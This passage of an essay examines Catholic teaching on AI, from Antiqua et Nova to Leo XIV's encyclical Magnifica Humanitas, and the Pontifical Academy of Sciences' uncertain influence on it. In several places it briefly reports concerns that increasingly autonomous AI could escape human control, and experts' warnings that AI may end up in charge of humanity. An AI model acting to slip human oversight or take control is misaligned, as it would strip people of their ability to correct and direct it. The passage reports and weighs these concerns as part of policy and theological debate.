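A commentary from AI and Faith, a multi-faith organisation, suggests the comparison is uneven. Humanity has a troubled relationship with truth, and not everyone cares for the natural world, yet the dicasteries treat both as marks of human intelligence. The commentary also questions why a relationship with an AI should count as inauthentic if someone enters it knowingly and finds it meaningful.

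The dicasteries can answer the first objection. They regard reason as a capacity that belongs to human nature "whether exercised well or poorly" (no. 15), so bad behaviour does not refute them. The second objection is harder to answer. Noreen Herzfeld, a professor of science and religion who worked on the culture dicastery's book about AI, told Regina Munch of the magazine Commonweal that computers can recognise emotional cues and reply with the right words while feeling nothing. She said we call people who do that sociopaths. She identifies what the machine lacks, but does not show that a user who already knows this is harmed. The dicasteries object mainly to deceiving people and to replacing human company (nos. 62 and 63), and neither applies to every such user.

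In another criticism, from Anglican theology, cadoyle argues on Substack that if intelligence makes us human, the next step is to measure humanity by cognitive ability, as people have done to disabled, elderly and foreign people. The dicasteries explicitly reject that step, writing that dignity "remains intact in all circumstances", including for an unborn child or an unconscious person (no. 34). But they also call intelligence an essential aspect of how God made humans in his image, so they need to explain how someone who cannot exercise it still bears the image. Gaudet, Herzfeld and colleagues (2024) supply an explanation in *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, the culture dicastery's book. They describe a person as the sort of being that ordinarily has such abilities, even if injury, immaturity or disability prevents their use.

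Defenders of the note reply that the functional definition is a philosophical choice too. In *Integral Intelligence*, localoptimumai writes that it treats intelligence as a black box that turns inputs into suitable outputs. National Catholic Register's *Ancient and New Wisdom on AI, One Year After 'Antiqua et Nova'* (2026) traces the idea of man as a machine to the eighteenth-century philosopher Julien de La Mettrie. The defenders are right that engineers have not proved the definition, but the note contains little to change the mind of someone who holds it for good reasons.

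### Responsibility and control

If machines do not think, they cannot be morally responsible for what they do. According to Antiqua et Nova, only a human being is a moral agent, who acts freely and accepts the consequences (no. 39). For any use of AI, the dicasteries want people to judge its purpose, the means it employs, and the view of the human person that its makers have built into it (nos. 40 to 42).

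*Antiqua et Nova* recognises that deep neural networks can reach solutions by routes that nobody understands, which makes it hard to say who is responsible when something goes wrong (no. 44). It therefore asks for accountability at every stage, with final responsibility for a decision resting on the people who make it. Users also share responsibility, because they are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated" (no. 46).

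In no. 45, the dicasteries write that AI systems pursue goals humans have assigned them, even when humans cannot reconstruct the paths they take. But they add that as systems become better at learning independently, people's ability to keep them serving human purposes "may effectively diminish". *AI and the Vatican* compares AI to a high-speed train, which outruns any walker but still needs someone to decide where it should go. That comparison would start to fail in the case no. 45 describes. The dicasteries ask how to ensure that AI works for people rather than against them, but offer no technical answer. Their principle of responsibility does not answer the question either, because a person can be to blame for handing over power and still be unable to take it back.

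### War and existential risk

The dicasteries use the term "existential risk" in the passage on war (nos. 98 to 103), long after that discussion of control. The passage begins with the traditional teaching that peace is more than the absence of war and depends on justice and patient diplomacy. They argue that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage, which weakens the principle that it must be a last resort, and could bring on a destabilizing arms race (no. 99). They repeat Francis's call to ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons (no. 100).

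The dicasteries then argue that it is a small step from machines that kill precisely on their own to machines capable of large-scale destruction. They report that some AI researchers fear such technology could act in ways that threaten whole regions or humanity itself, and they write, "This danger demands serious attention" (no. 101). They do not name the researchers. Hassabis, a member of the academy, signed a public statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but so did hundreds of others. The footnotes in no. 101 cite Francis and the Second Vatican Council on the destructive power of modern weapons, so the dicasteries seem to model the danger on the nuclear bomb.

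*Antiqua et Nova* says that the "theoretical risks" of AI deserve attention, but that "the more immediate and pressing concern" is what people with malicious intentions might do with it (no. 102). AI's future capabilities are unpredictable, it argues, but past atrocities show how human beings abuse power. Tighe told Vatican News that he hoped the note took a middle ground, without embracing "any of the apocalyptic visions".

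The ranking is reasonable as a judgement about which danger was nearest in early 2025, but the argument for it is weaker. History is good evidence of human malice, but it contains no highly capable autonomous systems, so it cannot show that the danger from them is small or distant. No. 45 also describes a loss of control that could happen without malice, and the dicasteries never connect the two passages. Their footnote to the ranking quotes Francis's peace message on sophisticated weapons reaching terrorists, which supports the worry about misuse but does not compare it with other dangers. The ranking may matter little for weapons policy, since the human control and strict ethical scrutiny that the dicasteries demand for military AI would reduce both dangers. It matters more for civilian systems, where preventing misuse and maintaining control are separate tasks.

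### Compared with the academy's statement of 2016

The Pontifical Academy of Sciences' 2016 statement also gave long-term danger lower priority than nearer problems, because its signatories saw no evidence that a runaway intelligence was imminent. *Antiqua et Nova* does not repeat that reassurance and treats the danger more seriously than the 2016 statement did.

The signatories and the dicasteries differ more deeply on what separates AI from people. The signatories wrote that AI "remains far from human", which suggests a gap that research might close, whereas the dicasteries hold that no amount of research would close it. The signatories also hoped that AI would shed light on the nature of intelligence, while the dicasteries take their account of intelligence largely from Aristotle, Augustine and Aquinas.

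Both groups worry that AI is eliminating jobs. The scientists were mainly concerned with incomes and gaps in knowledge. The dicasteries add that AI can deskill the workers who remain, put them under automated surveillance and make them keep pace with machines (no. 67). They also hold that people grow and take part in society through work, so compensating those who lose it would not be enough. Tighe had made the same point to Munch when discussing people in Silicon Valley who wanted some universal benefit for displaced workers.

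The resemblance is closer on inequality. The signatories feared that with companies controlling AI, its revenues might no longer reach people fairly. The dicasteries fear that a few large companies will take all the value that AI creates, leaving none for the businesses that use it (no. 64). They give no source for this, so it may have come from the academy. The signatories also asked for special attention to the goals that AI systems optimize, and the dicasteries call it essential to identify the objectives given to AI systems (no. 45). But both points were already in the culture dicastery's own publication, in which Gaudet and colleagues write about a handful of companies dominating the industry and cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book on the problem of control.

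*Antiqua et Nova* omits the academy's most distinctive proposals, which were outside civil boards and safety tests before release. The dicasteries do want regulators to monitor surveillance and legal rules to keep companies accountable. The closest they come to the academy's proposals is a line from Francis's peace message about judging technologies by human dignity before anyone uses them. Their other ethical principles could have come from many places. *AI and the Vatican* notes a "striking similarity" between these principles and UNESCO's recommendations of 2021 and 2023 and a UN General Assembly text of March 2024. It finds the essentials of those texts already in the Asilomar principles, which AI researchers and others published in 2017.

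### What the footnotes cite

On AI itself, the dicasteries rely mostly on Francis. The table shows how many notes cite each of his main statements on the subject. Some notes cite more than one.

| Text or speech by Francis | Notes citing it |
|---|---|
| Peace message for 2024 | 14 |
| G7 address, June 2024 | 14 |
| Message for the World Day of Social Communications, January 2024 | 8 |
| Address to the Minerva Dialogues, March 2023 | 7 |
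| Speech for the Pontifical Academy for Life, February 2020 | 4 |
| Address to the seminar on the digital age, September 2019 | 3 |
| Speech for the Academy of Sciences, September 2024 | 1 |

The dicasteries took the phrase "wisdom of the heart" from the communications message and use it for the understanding that people need and cannot get from machines. In no. 35 they also quote Francis's remark in that message that the word "intelligence" is potentially misleading.

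Note 85 supports the opening sentence of no. 40, which says that people can direct AI to good or bad ends. The note cites, in order, Francis's encyclical *Fratelli tutti*, his speech to the academy, and a work by the German philosopher Friedrich Dessauer. Almost any of Francis's speeches on AI would have supported the point equally well. The citation shows that the drafters knew he had addressed the academy, but not whether they had read its work.

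None of the 215 notes cites the academy's own work, including the 2016 statement, the proceedings and the 2021 book. Nor do they cite the Rome Call, only Francis's speech to the body that launched it. This suggests a habit of quoting the pope rather than the groups he addressed. But the drafters did not always follow it, and could as easily have cited the academy. They cited John McCarthy's 1955 research proposal and Alan Turing's 1950 paper for the history of AI, UNESCO for education, and a report by the UN's advisory body on AI, on which Benanti sat, for climate.

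The drafters certainly had the opportunity to hear from the academy. They were at work within weeks of its September plenary, where Tighe had moderated the panel that included Hassabis. According to note 5, they consulted one web page on 21 October 2024, and the latest speech they cite is from 15 November. In his interview about Antiqua et Nova, Tighe, one of its signatories, listed the "Pontifical Academies for the Sciences", which had been "convening scientists to talk about AI", among the bodies whose reflections it was meant to unite. This is the best evidence that the academy contributed something, but he did not mention any idea or passage that came from its meetings.

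By January 2025, journalists had begun to include the academy in accounts of the Vatican's work on AI. That month Colleen Dulle, writing in the magazine America, described its workshops of 2015 and 2016 as early steps, though the magazine had overlooked its AI meetings in 2021. She gave more space to Benanti, Microsoft and the Rome Call.

### The AI Research Group and its book

Notes 14 and 98 refer the reader to *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* for further discussion. Its authors belong to the AI Research Group, made up of North American theologians, philosophers and ethicists. The Centre for Digital Culture, part of the Vatican's culture dicastery, invited them to study AI. *How Should Faith Encounter AI?* (2023), from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University in California, names two of the center's staff as co-authors of *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*.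 The Markkula Center also supported the project.

The project grew out of a 2017 assembly of the Pontifical Council for Culture on the future of humanity. The group planned to meet in March 2020, but the pandemic forced it online, where three working groups met monthly until September 2022. It then gathered at Santa Clara and decided to write a position paper, which it largely finished in Rome in June 2023. The book, which has four lead authors and sixteen contributors, came out online that December and in print in 2024.

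Gaudet and colleagues organise the book around Francis's idea of "encounter", by which they mean sharing in another person's experience as well as exchanging information. The first part asks what persons, intelligence and consciousness are, and whether anyone can have a real relationship with a machine. The second applies Catholic social teaching to families, schools, medicine, politics, work and war. The dicasteries arranged their note in much the same order. Their two references to the book together cover pages 43 to 253, which is all of it except the introduction and a survey of secular AI ethics.

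The book and the note also overlap in content. Gaudet and colleagues reject definitions of intelligence based on behaviour alone, deny that current AI can have true empathy, and warn that people may turn it into an idol. The dicasteries make the same three points and discuss idolatry at some length (nos. 104 to 107). Tighe, who founded the Centre for Digital Culture, wrote the book's foreword in October 2023 and signed the note fifteen months later. In the foreword he compared the book to an *instrumentum laboris*, the working paper the Vatican prepares for a Church assembly, and credited the Academy of Sciences with convening "high-level meetings of experts".

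But the dicasteries did not adopt the book's main argument about machines. Gaudet and colleagues devote a full chapter to consciousness, which they consider necessary for both intelligence and relationships. The dicasteries mention self-awareness only briefly and base their argument on the body, relationships and the search for truth. They so avoided the question that had divided Dehaene, Gabriel and Singer in the academy's 2021 book.

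## Leo XIV's teaching on AI and the academies, 2025 to 2026

Francis died on 21 April 2025, less than three months after the dicasteries published *Antiqua et Nova*. On 8 May the cardinals elected an American, Robert Prevost, who took the name Leo XIV. Two days later he told them he had chosen the name mainly because of Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891) dealt with the condition of workers in the first great industrial revolution. He said the Church now had to offer its social teaching in response to "another industrial revolution" and to developments in AI that affect human dignity, justice and labour.

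The academy's signatories had told governments in 2016 to treat AI as a major industrial revolution, but Leo XIV could easily have made the comparison without them. Politicians and business leaders had been using it for years, and he had taken the name of Leo XIII, who wrote about workers' conditions during the Industrial Revolution.

### Messages and meetings in 2025

Leo's first longer text on AI was a message of 17 June to a conference in Rome on AI, ethics and corporate governance. He repeated what Francis had told the G7, that AI is "above all else a tool". He also quoted *Antiqua et Nova* to argue that access to data, however extensive, is not the same as intelligence. In the passage closest to the academy's work, Leo was concerned about AI's effects on children's "intellectual and neurological development".

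The academy is a possible source for Leo's remark, since "neurological" is an unusual word for a pope. The signatories of 2016 had worried about what intelligent assistants might do to children's developing brains, and the academy returned to the subject just before Leo's election, hosting a workshop at the Casina Pio IV in March 2025 on the risks and opportunities of AI for children. However, Leo did not mention the workshop, and the remark could have come from elsewhere, because parents, doctors and legislators in many countries were by then arguing about what screens do to young brains.

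In July Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, sent a message on Leo's behalf to AI for Good, a United Nations summit in Geneva. The message followed *Antiqua et Nova* on moral discernment, human relationships and the shared responsibility of developers and users. In it, Parolin also asked for coordinated local and global governance of AI, which became a larger theme for Leo the following year.

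In October 2025 the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences held a conference called "Digital Rerum Novarum". The title makes the same connection that Leo had made in May, so the organisers may have taken the idea from him. In November the Academy for Life held a congress on AI and medicine, to which Leo sent a message.

### The argument of *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo signed his first encyclical on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The Vatican published it on 25 May. Leo presented it himself, a task popes usually leave to cardinals. An introduction to *Full Text of ‘Magnifica Humanitas’* (Leo XIV, 2026) in the National Catholic Register places it in the line of social encyclicals that began with *Rerum Novarum*. The encyclical outranks every earlier papal or Vatican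 text on AI.

Leo describes AI systems as "cultivated" more than built, and as poorly understood (no. 98). This is a much better account than the one Francis gave the G7. Engineers choose a language model's network structure, its data and a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers. The model's abilities develop during training, without engineers writing out the rules by which it answers a question. The people who ran the training may be unable to explain a particular answer.

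The improvement suggests that someone familiar with current research had helped, and the wording suggests it may have been Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who studies the inner workings of neural networks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that Olah was fond of saying that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". The academy's 2016 statement contains nothing like this image. Olah also attended the presentation of the encyclical. However, other writers on AI were using the same image by then, so Leo's drafters could have found it without him. Had the phrase been unusual, it and Olah's attendance would together have been fairly strong evidence under the tests of influence.

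After describing how AI systems work, Leo writes that they have no experience, body or conscience (no. 99). They do not feel joy or pain, he says, or know "from within" what love, work or responsibility mean. He also lists practical problems, including the energy and water that data centres use (no. 101) and the use of AI for surveillance, manipulation and discrimination (nos. 103 and 150).

Leo asks for a slower pace of development (no. 106). If even the makers of a system understand it poorly, they have good reason to study it before releasing a more powerful one. But a careful company or country that slows down alone may let a careless one take the lead. A slower pace therefore depends on agreement between rivals and some way of checking that they keep to it. This is why Leo's appeals for international institutions (no. 64) matter to his request. Without such institutions, mostly the companies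 and countries that are already careful would heed it.

Leo's treatment of alignment goes further than that of *Antiqua et Nova*, which asked how to keep AI working for people but did not discuss alignment research. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals and values its developers intend. Leo considers alignment insufficient if only a few people choose those values (no. 107). A system might do exactly what its makers wanted and still serve a monopoly or an authoritarian government, in which case better alignment would only make it serve them more reliably.

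This is a good argument, but it covers only half of the problem. Giving more people a say in the values does not help if nobody can make a system hold to them, and no. 98 gives some reason to fear that nobody can. The signatories of 2016 worried about the goals that designers give AI systems, but not about who had the right to choose those goals. Leo's question about who has that right is closer to Catholic social doctrine's old concern with concentrated power.

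Leo also writes that AI must be "disarmed" (no. 110), a word that covers more than weapons. When he used it again in October 2026, it followed a warning about people whom officials reduce to entries in a border-control database. On war (nos. 197 to 200), he warns of autonomous weapons without adequate safeguards and requires "effective, informed and responsible" human oversight of decisions about life, freedom and force. "Informed" matters most in practice, because an officer who approves a machine's list of targets without the time or information to question it has only nominal control. Francis had made the same point to the G7 with his example of a judge and a program that predicts reoffending.

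### An objection about experience

Leo's two descriptions of AI are hard to reconcile. If researchers understand these systems poorly (no. 98), it is not obvious how he can know that they feel nothing (no. 99). Someone who thinks consciousness depends on how a system processes information, as Dehaene and his co-authors argued in the academy's 2021 book, would want to examine that processing before ruling consciousness out. On that view, researchers' poor understanding is a reason to doubt Leo's claim. If he is wrong, people could be creating beings that can suffer while assuring each other that they are tools.

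Leo's position can reasonably be defended. He concludes that AI has no experience from what people already know about it, that it has no living body and has not grown up among other people, rather than from an inspection of the machinery. In the Catholic account of the person, joy and pain belong to a living creature, so a gap in the science of neural networks does not change his conclusion. A chatbot's fluent talk about feelings does not prove him wrong either, since it learned to talk from people who have feelings.

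The reply will satisfy readers who agree that experience needs a living body. Others will dispute that premise, which no. 99 states more than it defends. Leo's practical conclusion is easier to defend than his certainty. He opposes legal personhood for AI because it could let the people responsible for harm shift the blame to the machine, and that danger exists whether or not the machine feels anything. His argument does not rule out every kind of protection for AI. The law forbids cruelty to animals without making them legal persons, and states could do something similar for AI if evidence of suffering ever appeared.

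### Sources and reception of the encyclical

Notes 140 to 224 of the encyclical cite *Antiqua et Nova* but never the academy. They show where Leo found part of his argument, but not whether the academy is missing from the encyclical as a whole. The earlier notes matter more for that question, especially note 123, which concerns previous contributions by the Church and is the most likely place for the academy's scientists to appear.

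Early Catholic comment was favourable. Massaro (2026), in *A.I. and the human person*, credited Leo with measured judgements about the technology's features, promises and risks. The Council on Foreign Relations, a secular American think tank, also took notice. Its *Religion and Foreign Policy Webinar* (2026), held on 30 July, brought together the Catholic bioethicist Michael Baggot, the Council's nuclear security specialist Erin Dumbacher, and Brian Green of the Markkula Center, which had supported the culture dicastery's book on AI.

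Nuclear weapons were also on the agenda of a summit at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate south of Rome, from 14 to 16 July. Adibuah (2026) reported in *Pope's encyclical sparks Vatican summit on AI, nuclear disarmament* that the experts met in response to the pope's encyclical.

### The academy's plenary, September 2026

On 24 September Leo received the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, which was meeting on "The Future of Science in a Changing World". He began his address, *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (Leo XIV, 2026), by thanking Turkson, the chancellor, and von Braun, the president. He then called their theme timely because digitalization, AI and robotics are changing the world so quickly, a point he quoted from his own encyclical.

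Leo first expressed hope that AI might lead to breakthroughs in medicine, food, energy and the understanding of the universe. He then discussed the risks of surveillance and discrimination, cyber capabilities, autonomous weapons, and the demand for energy and water, citing the encyclical for almost every one. He told the scientists that every technology reflects some understanding of the human person, and that growing power must come with growing responsibility.

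He then spoke at greater length about climate change. He welcomed the summits on climate resilience that the academy had organised over two years with the Academy of Social Sciences, and praised them for including young people, public authorities and members of different religions as well as scientists. He did not mention any of the academy's meetings on AI in his remarks on that subject.

Francis had at least welcomed the academy's work on AI regulation in his 2024 speech. Four months after publishing an encyclical on AI, Leo could easily have said that the academy's discussions had helped him with it, but he did not do so in his passage on AI. This is only slight evidence against their influence, but it suggests that he thought of the academy first as an authority on climate.

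Four days later, reporters asked Leo about AI on the flight home from a visit to France. Dulle reported in *Pope Leo is not ‘in panic mode’ about an A.I. catastrophe* (2026) that he was not "in panic mode" about a catastrophe but did not think people could "just sit back". His next audience on the subject included scientists who were much more alarmed.

### Five considerations for AI scientists, October 2026

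The Academy for Life ran the meeting of 30 October with the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with extreme risks from AI. The institute had organised the conference that produced the Asilomar principles of 2017, and in 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) described the day as a chance for the Vatican's AI commission to talk with experts. The commission's members come from several Vatican departments.

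The speakers included Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who chairs the institute, and Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist whose book on the control of AI Gaudet and colleagues had cited. Valérie Pisano, who has led the Montreal AI institute Mila, also spoke. So did the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's methods. In *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026), he printed the English text of the five considerations that Leo put to the group:

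1. The future of AI is not predetermined. People have a responsibility to guide its applications, change them and sometimes reject them. A reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control.
2. Machines are tools and not persons. Granting them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people facing "a faceless entity".
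3. People must never delegate certain decisions. Those about life, freedom and the use of force need human oversight, and Leo encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva that November to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.
4. AI must serve the common good, with its benefits shared fairly and especially with those most in need.
5. The ethical principles are mostly known already. What the world lacks is institutions to apply them, above all international ones, and Leo called this "perhaps the most urgent" challenge.

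The official Italian text, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), differs from the English at the start of the third consideration. The English describes a person on "a target list", which suggests war, while the Italian refers to a list of suspects, which suggests policing, but the demand for oversight applies to both.

Leo was also firmer about weapons in October than in September. In September he told the academy that autonomous weapons could bring new dangers if developers or armies worked without safeguards and oversight. In October he wanted steps towards a ban, and he recalled Francis telling the G7 that no machine should choose to take a human life. The Geneva meeting was only weeks away, which may explain the difference better than the change of audience does.

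The fifth consideration comes closer to the academy's 2016 proposals than anything else in these papal statements. Leo asked for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability", so that people could examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm. His call for independent oversight resembles the signatories' proposal for outside civil boards, and goes further than Francis did in 2020 or 2023. But such oversight, a fairly unusual proposal in 2016, had since become a standard demand in debates about AI, and Leo did not mention the other half of the academy's idea, safety tests before release.

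The day's speakers probably didn't shape the address either. According to Marcus, Pisano had argued that people mistake the present path of AI for an inevitable one, which is almost exactly Leo's first consideration. But she spoke just before the group met the pope, and his text at that point refers to two passages of an encyclical published in May. The meeting was more useful as a way to influence later Vatican work. Marcus told the room that he agreed with many of Tegmark's recommendations for what "the commission might put forward", so Tegmark was offering Vatican officials proposals as well as warnings.

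Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI* (2026) reports Tegmark's public response. He cited predictions by heads of AI companies that AI, not humans, will be in charge, and said that "with strong moral leadership" the Vatican could help steer AI onto a better path. The headline presents this as praise for leadership already given, but his sentence is conditional and reads more like a request.

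Russell was more blunt, saying that the leading developers admit there is a good chance that every human will die if they succeed in building superhuman machines, and that "we must turn aside from this trajectory before it is too late". Leo did not mention extinction in any of his five considerations, but his preference for systems whose consequences people can foresee and control supports a similar conclusion in calmer terms. He told the scientists that he thought they shared "a certain sense of unease" about how AI was developing, and added that not enough was being done.

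Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, who had succeeded Paglia as president of the Academy for Life, said the meeting was valuable because it brought different perspectives together. Within weeks, more than twenty Nobel laureates came to Rome for a larger summit on AI, peace and human dignity and met the pope, according to EWTN News' *Nobel laureates meet Pope Leo XIV to discuss AI’s impact* (2026), published on 2 December.
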